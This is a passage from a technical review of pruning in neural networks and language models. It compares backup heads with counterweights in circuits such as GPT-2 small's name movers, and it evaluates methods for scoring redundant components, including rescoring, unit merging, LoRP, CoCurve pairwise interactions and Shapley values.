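The slope γ is negative for a counterweight and positive for a relay, a component that passes the core's signal on. For one unit in the Qwen model, the intercept a is about −1.78 and γ is about −1.16. On the fitted line, the unit's contribution is −2.94 in the intact model and −1.78 when the core no longer distinguishes true from false. This change appears to offset 1.16 of the loss, but the unit's contribution favors the wrong verdict in both cases.

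Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components, mostly single units, selected because their weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false". Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. The proportion of counterweights elsewhere could be very different.

The straight lines predicted results at doses left out of the fit reasonably well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation in each model. A curve predicted them better, so the straight line is only a useful approximation. A measure computed from the weights alone also predicted fairly well which components would have the steepest slopes, but not whether those slopes would be positive or negative. This supports the claim that the coupling exists before any ablation.

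Variation in the dose may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. Ordinary ablations use the same replacement rule for every prompt, but the resulting dose depends on the prompt's activations, so even a perfectly regular response would look erratic to someone who didn't know the dose. For two of GPT-2 small's name movers, replacing the output with its average gave a typical dose near 0, but for one of these heads, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of the sentence pairs.

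Ahmad and colleagues also applied their test to the name-mover circuit. They changed the outputs of two of the three name movers and measured ten known heads in later layers. Seven followed the straight-line rule, all with negative slopes. A negative name mover had the steepest slope, −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

Two backup heads did not respond measurably, including head 6 in layer 10. Yet Gong and colleagues use this head as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution triples from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are removed.

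The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Gong and colleagues set all three name movers to zero, while Ahmad and colleagues shifted the outputs of two of them towards what those heads produce on the same sentence with the names exchanged. Halfway through that shift, the two heads still write a mixture of both names, so a backup that responds when no name has arrived might stay inactive. The result also depends on the reference convention, since all ten heads, including this one, met Ahmad and colleagues' criteria under another convention they tried.

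### What would separate the two accounts?

A pure dormant backup would contribute nothing in the intact model, and it might have a threshold below which damage to other parts causes no response. A pure counterweight would oppose the answer in the intact model, and even the slightest damage to those parts would start to weaken its opposition.

A straight-line response isn't enough to distinguish a backup from a counterweight. In the formula from Gong and colleagues' proof, the backup contributes (1 − q)b when the primary works at strength q, so its contribution rises linearly from 0 at full strength to b when the primary is gone. The slope with respect to q is negative, so the backup would count as a counterweight under Ahmad and colleagues' definition, although it never opposes anything. The informative measurements are whether the component helps or opposes in the intact model, and whether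 its response has a threshold.

Gong and colleagues turned the three name movers down in four equal steps and measured how much removing a backup reduced the margin at each step.

| Strength of the name movers | Average damage from removing one backup |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.047 |
| 75% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 25% | 0.090 |
| 0% | 0.104 |

The increase is almost perfectly steady, which favours Ahmad and colleagues' view that the response is gradual and starts at once. But the first value is positive, so on average the backups already help a little in the intact model instead of opposing the answer. The joint removals also suggest that the backups help. Removing the eight backups after the name movers raises the total damage from 0.28 to 1.30. If they merely opposed the answer less, removing them would do no further damage.

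The evidence for GPT-2 small best fits a combination of two effects. The backup heads help a little while the name movers are intact and more as the name movers weaken. Other heads, especially the negative name movers, also suppress the answer less as the name movers weaken.

Individual heads could still have thresholds even though their average rises steadily. If eight heads switched on at eight different strengths, their average might also rise smoothly. A better test would turn the name movers down in small steps towards zero and plot each backup head separately, using both groups' measures on the same sentences. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their account would be wrong if a component had almost no coupling in the intact model but became active after an ablation. They also accept that their results don't rule out such a component.

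### Which kind of repair makes a low score dangerous?

In pruning, the difference between a backup and a counterweight matters most when both parts of a pair are removed. Suppose a primary component contributes 1 to an output. In one network, a backup fully replaces the primary when it is removed. In another, a counterweight subtracts 0.7 while the primary is present and nothing when it is removed. The table shows the loss of output, so a negative number means the output rises.

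| Removal | Primary and backup | Primary and counterweight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primary only | 0 | 0.3 |
| Other component only | 0 | −0.7 |
| Both | 1 | 0.3 |

The primary's score is lower than its direct effect of 1 in both networks. With a counterweight, the low score does little harm, because removing both components damages the output no more than removing the primary alone, but with a backup, removing both destroys the output. Evidence that a score predicts single removals well, such as Segee and Carter's early result, does not rule out this failure.

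Counterweights can still cause errors in a pruning method that doesn't update its scores. If the method removes the counterweight first, the primary's true saliency rises from 0.3 to 1, because nothing cancels its contribution any more. The old score of 0.3 would then understate the primary's importance.

If backup parts respond gradually, a test may be able to find hidden importance without completely removing the primary part. Weakening the primary by a tenth should slightly change the measured effects of its backups, unless they respond only past a threshold.

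## Can a score take account of removing several parts together?

A score can partly account for removing several parts together. Measuring every component again after each removal protects the last of several interchangeable parts, but requires many more measurements. Other methods merge duplicates, estimate the interaction between every pair of components, or average a component's effect over many different removals. Each of these methods still fails on some kind of redundancy.

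### Scoring again after each removal

Hinostroza and colleagues removed eight of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B, scoring each layer by how much accuracy on mathematical instructions fell without it. Accuracy was 0.22 when they removed the eight lowest-scoring layers in one step, and 0.44 when they removed one layer at a time and rescored the remaining layers before each removal.

The scores changed a lot as layers were removed. Layer 17 was moderately important at first and became highly important after some later layers were removed, as would be expected if their functions overlapped. Several other layers had seemed harmful because removing any one of them raised accuracy, but they became neutral or useful once layer 23 was removed. A one-shot ranking would have counted much the same improvement several times.

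Both accuracies were measured on the same data used to compute the scores, so they may overstate the advantage of repeating the measurements. A second comparison, on LLaMA-3-8B, used separate test questions. For each of eight benchmarks, Hinostroza and colleagues scored the layers on the training questions, removed a quarter of the model and tested the result. The table shows the average accuracy.

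| Score | One-shot | Rescored after each removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured accuracy | 60.6% | 67.5% |
| Change in the direction of the model's output | 51.8% | 57.6% |
| Taylor estimate | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Measured perplexity | 55.5% | 54.9% |
| Cosine similarity of a layer's input and output | 59.9% | 59.5% |

Rescoring helped measured accuracy most, but more than half of that gain came from one benchmark of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 52.2% to 84.0%. The one-shot version did slightly better on three of the eight benchmarks.

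Rescoring did not improve pruning by cosine similarity because the scores hardly change when a layer is removed. The removal alters only the inputs of later layers, and usually not by much. If two layers can do the same job, removing one leaves the other's cosine score low, although the model now depends on it. Rescoring can protect the remaining layer only if its score responds to the removal. This may explain why some earlier studies that Hinostroza and colleagues cite found one-shot pruning as good as iterative pruning, since at least one of them used cosine similarity.

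Recomputing a bad score repeatedly may also fail to improve it. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, tested SLEB, an iterative method, on Llama-3.1-8B. With seven of 32 layers removed, perplexity was 679 and average task accuracy was 44.9%. Their own one-shot method gave a perplexity of 42 and an accuracy of 57.2%.

Removing eight of 32 layers one at a time, and measuring the remaining layers again after each removal, takes 32 + 31 + … + 25 = 228 measurements. Measuring each layer only once takes 32, while testing every possible set of eight would take 10.5 million. For a model with 70 billion weights, Hinostroza and colleagues estimated that removing half of the model would take between 1.1 and 8.5 days on two large graphics processors, depending on the calibration data.

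Removing several components per round saves time but can again delete every copy of a redundant component. Suppose that any one of ten copies can do a job alone, and that every other component has a higher score. With three removals per round, the number of copies falls to seven, then four, then one. The last copy now scores high and stays. With two removals per round, the number falls to eight, six, four and then two. Each of the last two still scores zero because the other is present, so the next round deletes both. A smaller batch is therefore not always safer, and only single removals guarantee that one copy survives.

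A method that removes one part at a time also never starts on a pair of parts that cancel each other, because removing either part alone does harm, as the earlier example showed. Hinostroza and colleagues call their own procedure "inherently suboptimal" for this kind of reason. They suggest a search that can backtrack and try removals that look bad at first, but measuring accuracy is too slow for such a search to be practical.

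### Merging units that do the same thing

Another approach is to look for duplicates directly. In 1988, Sietsma and Dow described a procedure in which a person inspects a trained network and applies two rules. If a unit's output is constant on all the training examples, the person removes it and adjusts the biases of the units it feeds. If several units always have identical or opposite outputs, the person merges them into one and combines their outgoing weights.

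For identical units, the weights simply add up. Suppose instead that one unit outputs a, which is 0 or 1, and another always outputs the opposite, 1 − a. If their outgoing weights are 3 and 1, the next unit receives

3a + (1 − a) = 2a + 1.

One unit with a weight of 2, plus 1 added to the next unit's bias, does exactly the same job.

Merging also works on pairs that single-removal scores overrate. In an earlier example, two units had the same activation and outgoing weights of 5 and −4, so removing either one alone did great damage. Merging them gives one unit with a weight of 1 and does no damage. If the weights had been 5 and −5, the merged weight would be zero and both units could be removed.

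Real units are almost never exactly identical or constant, so the person applying the rules had to judge what was close enough. Sietsma and Dow also had a second stage, which removed units that the next layer could do without in principle. For example, two on-off units are enough to tell four training examples apart, so a third is unnecessary. But the remaining two may present the information in a form that the next layer can't use. A unit in that layer might need to switch on when exactly one of the two is on, which a single on-off unit can't compute. The procedure then has to add a layer, so it tends to turn short, wide networks into long, narrow ones.

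On a test problem, the procedure found fairly small networks that solved the task and generalised well. Networks of that size trained from random weights could not learn the task reliably.

Comparing units in pairs misses a redundant unit that only a combination of others can replace. Suppose one unit's output is always the average of two others, which vary independently and by the same amount. Its correlation with each of them is only 0.71, yet it is completely redundant. If its outgoing weight is 2, we can delete it and add 1 to the outgoing weight of each of the other two without changing the network's output.

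Fanelli and Castellano (1997), in *An iterative pruning algoritm for feed-forward neural networks*, turned this into a general method. It removes a unit and changes the remaining weights so that the next layer receives the same totals as before, which is how the lecture slides *Introduction To ANN lesson 5* state the goal. If the method removes unit h, then for every receiving unit i and every training example, the changes δᵢⱼ should satisfy

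Σⱼ≠ₕ δᵢⱼ yⱼ = wᵢₕ yₕ,

where yⱼ is the output of unit j on that example and wᵢₕ is the weight from h to i. The left side is what the other units add after the change, and the right side is what the removed unit supplied. There are usually more equations than unknowns, so the method finds the changes that leave the smallest total squared mismatch. It then moves on to another unit, as long as performance on the training set does not get worse.

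The mismatch that remains is itself a useful score. It is zero for a unit that the others can replace, however active that unit is. But the score is reliable only with enough data. If a layer has 1,000 units and we use only 500 examples, the other 999 units can usually reproduce any unit's outputs on those examples exactly, so every unit looks redundant, even though the replacement may fail on new inputs.

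### Uniqueness as part of the score

Santacroce and colleagues built the distinction between sensitive and unique units into a pruning method called Globally Unique Movement. It prunes a language model gradually during fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. For each weight, the method keeps a running total of the negative of the weight's value times its gradient. This total rises when training pushes the weight away from zero. A unit's score combines the totals for its weights. The method also lowers a unit's score in proportion to the average cosine similarity between its outputs and those of the other units.

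They tested it on GPT-Neo-125m, a small language model, on the task of turning questions into database queries. The table shows accuracy with 10% of the MLP units left. The full model scored 65.92%. The last column adds distillation, which means training the pruned model to imitate the full one.

| Method | Without distillation | With distillation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Magnitude | 61.10% | 63.90% |
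| Random | 62.27% | 64.63% |
| Movement score alone | 64.23% | 65.17% |
| Movement score with uniqueness | 63.81% | 65.65% |

Uniqueness improved results by about half a point with distillation and worsened them by about as much without it. The pattern was the same on GPT-2 small, with smaller differences of about 0.2 points. Accounting for duplicates evidently matters less here than distilling from a full model.

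The penalty may also detect duplicates poorly because it averages similarity over the whole layer. In a layer of 3,072 units, a unit with one exact copy and no resemblance to the rest has an average similarity of about 0.0003, almost the same as that of a unit with no copy. A unit's largest similarity to any other unit would indicate a duplicate more directly. Since two copies receive the same penalty, the method has to rely on gradual pruning to remove one before the other.

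### Clusters of similar layers

Yun and colleagues applied a similar idea to whole layers. Their method, LoRP, records the input of every layer on 128 passages of web text and computes the cosine similarity between the inputs of each pair of layers. It then groups layers with similar inputs into two, three or four clusters. The number of clusters rises with the average similarity, from two at 0.5 or below (as in Llama-3.1-8B) to four above about 0.62 (as in Qwen3-14B).

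LoRP first removes from each cluster the layer most similar, on average, to the other members. It then repeatedly finds the cluster whose remaining layers are most alike and removes another layer from it. It never removes the first or last layer. The second stage skips any cluster with fewer than two removable layers left, so it never empties a cluster, whereas a plain one-shot ranking can.

Spreading the first removals over the clusters helped. On Qwen3-8B with seven of 36 layers removed, perplexity on web text was 27.4 with this step and 60.9 without it. LoRP also usually had lower perplexity than three other one-shot methods, but it led less consistently in task accuracy. With seven layers removed from Llama-3.1-8B, LoRP's average perplexity over three text collections was 42.0, compared with 67.2 for ShortGPT, but their average task accuracies were nearly equal, at 57.2% and 57.1%. With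 nine layers removed, another method, LaCo, was slightly more accurate than LoRP.

Yun and colleagues acknowledge that two layers with similar inputs need not do the same job. This is a serious limitation in a transformer, because neighbouring layers have similar inputs whenever the first adds little to the residual stream, regardless of what each layer computes. One could look up a fact and the next could work on grammar. For neighbours, the similarity is the same quantity that ShortGPT uses to score the first layer. The clusters therefore spread the removals out, but they don't identify layers that can replace each other.

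All these searches for duplicates would miss a primary component and its dormant backup if the two behave differently in the intact model. The backup's output may be close to zero, or unrelated to the primary's, until the primary is removed.

### Estimating interactions between pairs

Combinatorial Brain Surgeon, by Yu and colleagues, searches for weights whose removal effects cancel out. It scores a whole set at once by including the off-diagonal terms, then adjusts the remaining weights. In the earlier example with an off-diagonal entry of −0.9, such a search can pick the coupled pair directly. The method uses a heuristic because finding the best set exactly is impractical. A network with a million weights already has about 500 billion pairs.

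*CoCurve* keeps the number of pairs manageable by working with larger components. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it divides the removable parts into 256 groups of attention heads and 512 groups of MLP units. These 768 components form 294,528 pairs. The method estimates how the components in every pair interact without removing any two together.

It measures damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the pruned model predicts the same probabilities as the original and grows as the two sets of probabilities become more different. Like the layer-wise error, KL is at its minimum in the intact model, so the estimate needs no gradient term. For small changes, KL is about half the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its original probability.

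The procedure starts by running the intact model on 128 passages of web text and storing the logits at 128 positions in each. It then switches off one component at a time and records how the logits change. Let δᵤ be the change from removing component u. If the changes from two removals simply add up, the estimated joint damage is

½ Var(δᵤ + δᵥ) = ½ Var(δᵤ) + ½ Var(δᵥ) + Cov(δᵤ, δᵥ).

The first two terms are the damage from each removal on its own, and the covariance is the interaction between them. It is positive if the two removals push the predictions in similar directions and negative if they push in opposite directions. The estimate can therefore account for both duplicate components and pairs that cancel each other, as can any quadratic model with off-diagonal entries. It takes one run per component to measure all the changes in the predictions, and the remaining computation is multiplication.

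The method then chooses components one at a time. The cost of removing u next is

½ Var(δᵤ) + λ × the sum of Cov(δᵤ, δᵥ) over all components v already removed,

divided by the number of weights in u. The factor λ lies between 0 and 1 and weakens the interactions. Different values of λ lead to different sets, 303 of them for this model when removing 20%. The method measures the KL of each set on fresh text and keeps the set with the lowest.

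In Mistral-Nemo-12B, one group of attention heads had a lower score on its own than a group of MLP units (237.0 versus 239.3, in the same arbitrary units). Interactions with the components already removed added 4.9 to the attention group's score and 2.4 to the MLP group's. The totals were 241.9 and 241.7, so the method removed the MLP group instead.

### How much the interactions help

Setting λ to zero makes the method rank parts by the damage from removing each one alone, which gives a fair comparison. The table shows the pruned models' perplexity on Wikipedia text and their average score on 12 tasks, without retraining.

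| Model and share removed | Perplexity without interactions | Perplexity with interactions | Task score without interactions | Task score with interactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 20% | 17.1 | 16.7 | 45.8 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 30% | 49.0 | 34.8 | 39.8 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 20% | 13.1 | 12.9 | 55.1 | 56.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 30% | 26.0 | 21.6 | 48.7 | 49.0 |

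Including the interactions helped in every case, and perplexity improved most when more parts were removed. The last gain in task score, 0.3 points, is too small to mean much. In three models that process both images and text, the interactions added 0.9 to 7.6 points.

The interactions improved the choice of which attention and MLP components to remove, apart from any effect on how many of each the method removed. *CoCurve* also reports results with those numbers fixed at the values obtained from the separate scores. KL on fresh text still fell in all four cases, by more than with the full method.

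Part of the method's lead over its competitors comes from the separate scores. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 30% removed, the separate scores alone slightly outperformed LLM-Pruner, the best of the older methods, which had a perplexity of 26.6 and a task score of 48.0. Interactions account for most of the improvement in perplexity but only 0.3 of the one-point gain in task score.

The lead was larger on Mistral-Small-24B. With 30% removed, the new method's perplexity was 20.5, compared with 78.8 for the best older method. With 20% removed, random removal had a slightly lower perplexity than the new method, 8.7 compared with 9.0, but scored almost 3 points lower on the tasks.

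After light retraining, the method's advantage was smaller and less consistent. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 30% removed, its task score was 53.7, compared with 51.9 for random removal, the best of the four alternatives. For Mistral-Small-24B with 20% removed, its score was 64.4, compared with 64.3 for random removal and 65.5 for LLM-Pruner.

The estimated interactions are also unreliable at full strength. In six models, leaving them out raised KL by 2.5% to 9.6% relative to the chosen set, while using them at full strength (λ = 1) raised it by 12.4% to 747%. This is probably because small errors add up. After 150 removals, a component's score contains one term for the damage from removing it alone and 150 estimated interactions.

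For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the whole procedure took 17.4 hours on one graphics processor and produced pruned models of five sizes. Remeasuring every remaining component after each removal would take far longer. Removing 151 of the 768 components, as the method did at 20% pruning, would then require about 105,000 measurements, rather than 768 plus the tests of the candidate sets.

### Removing components with low scores and strong interactions

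A component can have a low separate score and still interact strongly with others. *CoCurve* calls a component a bridge unit if its separate score is in the lowest 40% and the total size of its interactions is in the highest 40%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 87 bridge units among its 768 components.

To test whether bridge units matter, the researchers pruned two copies of each of five models by 20%. In one copy, they removed all the bridge units. In the other, they removed the same number of components that matched the bridge units in type and size and had equally low scores, but interacted only weakly. They filled the rest of the quota with the same components in both copies. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each copy lost 169 components, 82 of which were removed from both.

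| Model | Task score after removing weakly coupled components | Task score after removing bridge units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.4 | 41.9 |
| Falcon3-7B | 52.9 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56.2 | 45.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56.8 | 44.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 56.7 | 34.3 |

The 12 tasks fall into four groups, such as science questions and reading, so the five models give 20 results. Removing the bridge units did more damage in 19 of the 20, by up to 23.7 points. Removing many components together can therefore do very different amounts of damage, even when their separate scores are the same.

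It is less clear that the interactions themselves caused this. Interactions were strongest in early layers in all ten language models examined, so removing the bridge units also tended to remove earlier components. When only components from the same layer were compared, the extra loss fell from 10.7 points to 2.0 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 6.5 to 0.4 on Llama-3.2-3B. This stricter test also removed fewer bridge units (42 and 35, respectively), so the extra loss would have shrunk somewhat anyway. The effect stayed in the same direction, but much of its size may be due to the removed components being in earlier layers.

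### Why a dormant backup escapes the pair estimates

All 294,528 interactions are calculated from 768 single removals. If removing a dormant backup alone leaves every logit unchanged, then δ is zero for that backup, and so is its covariance with every other component. The same is true of the primary if its backup replaces it perfectly. The estimated damage from removing both is then zero, although the actual damage could be total. Adjusting λ can't help, because it only multiplies an interaction that is already zero.

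Any quadratic model at a minimum has this limit, but assuming that logit changes add up causes further errors when the repair is only partial. For the name movers and backups in GPT-2 small, adding the separate changes would predict a margin loss of 0.67, about half the actual 1.30. Since estimated damage grows with the square of the change, the damage estimate for this margin would be nearly four times too small.

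Errors of that size don't seem to dominate when the method prunes a typical model. In Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers removed sets of low-scoring components ranging from two components to a quarter of the prunable weights. They compared the predicted damage with the same quantity computed from the actual joint change in the logits. The prediction was between 0.67 and 1.18 times the actual value, so the actual damage was at most about 1.5 times as large as predicted. This is good evidence about average predictions on ordinary text, but the test could still miss a backup that matters only for a rare task.

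Ranking whole sets also worked fairly well. For 26 sets, each making up 20% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, predicted and measured damage had a rank correlation of 0.87. Fourteen of the sets were random and clearly worse than the rest, which made the ranking easier. Among the other 12, the correlation was 0.55.

Finding a dormant backup requires removing its primary first, as conditional co-ablation does. Removing all 294,528 pairs would find every backup that replaces a single component, but it would miss a job that any one of three components can do. The single removals took 12.6 hours, including the calculations. At that speed, removing every pair would take about 200 days on one graphics processor.

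### Averaging over many removal sets

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, accounts for removals of every size. A component's Shapley value is the damage added by removing it when all the components are removed one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

The Shapley value corrects the errors of single removal in these two cases. For a primary and a perfect backup, the first removal does no damage and the second does 1 unit. Each component is removed second in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5, while single removal would give both 0. For a cancelling pair, the first removal does 1 unit of damage and the second repairs it, which counts as −1. Each component is removed first in half of the orders, so both get 0, while single removal would give both 1.

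The second result depends on which other units can be removed. In the earlier example, a third unit supplied the target output of 1, and the calculation above keeps it in place. If we can remove the third unit too, its value is 1, and the pair's positive and negative units have values of 1 and −1. The positive unit now gets credit because it could supply the output if the third unit were gone. A method that removes the unit with the lowest value first would delete the negative unit, a step that ordinary rescoring would never take. This raises the error from 0 to 1, but deleting either of the other two units then returns the error to 0 with a single unit left.

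Ghorbani and Zou applied this idea to image networks in *Neuron Shapley* (2020). Removing just the 30 filters with the highest values left Inception-v3, a large image classifier, practically unable to recognise photographs. So high values identify filters that the network needs. The result is weaker evidence about whether many filters with low values can safely be removed together, which is what matters for pruning.

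Calculating the values exactly would require testing every subset, so researchers sample random orders instead. Each order takes about one run of the model per component. With 1,000 orders, the estimate of 0.5 for a backup would typically be off by about 0.016, but that many orders would take about 768,000 runs for the 768 components of the Llama model. Ghorbani and Zou reduced the work by stopping partway through an order once the network had lost nearly all its accuracy, and by taking most of the samples for filters whose place in the ranking was still uncertain.

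A later paper, *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, compares several ways to approximate Shapley values for image networks. Hinostroza and colleagues mention that other researchers have estimated Shapley values for whole layers of language models.

Random orders give equal weight to every stage of the removal, including stages at which most of the network is missing, so they poorly match the situation of someone who wants to remove 20%. Equal weighting can also hide backups. Suppose a network stops working once a tenth of its components are gone. A random order removes both a primary and its backup before that point only about 1% of the time, so their interaction hardly affects their values. Averaging only over sets of the size someone plans to remove would be more relevant, but the result would no longer be the Shapley value.

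Copies also remain a problem. Suppose any one of k copies can do a job, and losing that job causes damage of 1. Only removing the last copy causes damage, and each copy is last in 1/k of the possible removal orders, so each gets a score of 1/k. These scores correctly add up to the damage from removing all the copies, but they don't show that the first k − 1 removals do no damage and the last does all of it.

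Suppose a network has ten such copies, each worth 0.1 by this measure, and ten other units that do separate jobs worth 0.15 each. The goal is to remove ten of the 20 units.

| Method | Units removed | Total damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-removal scores, one-shot | Ten copies | 1 |
| Shapley values, one-shot | Ten copies | 1 |
| Shapley values, rescored after each removal | Four copies and six other units | 0.9 |
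| Single-removal scores, rescored after each removal | Nine copies and one other unit | 0.15 |

Rescoring hardly helps the Shapley value here. After four copies are removed, each of the other six has a value of 1/6, or about 0.167. That is more than the 0.15 of each unit with a separate job, so the method removes those units next, although five more copies could be removed without any damage.
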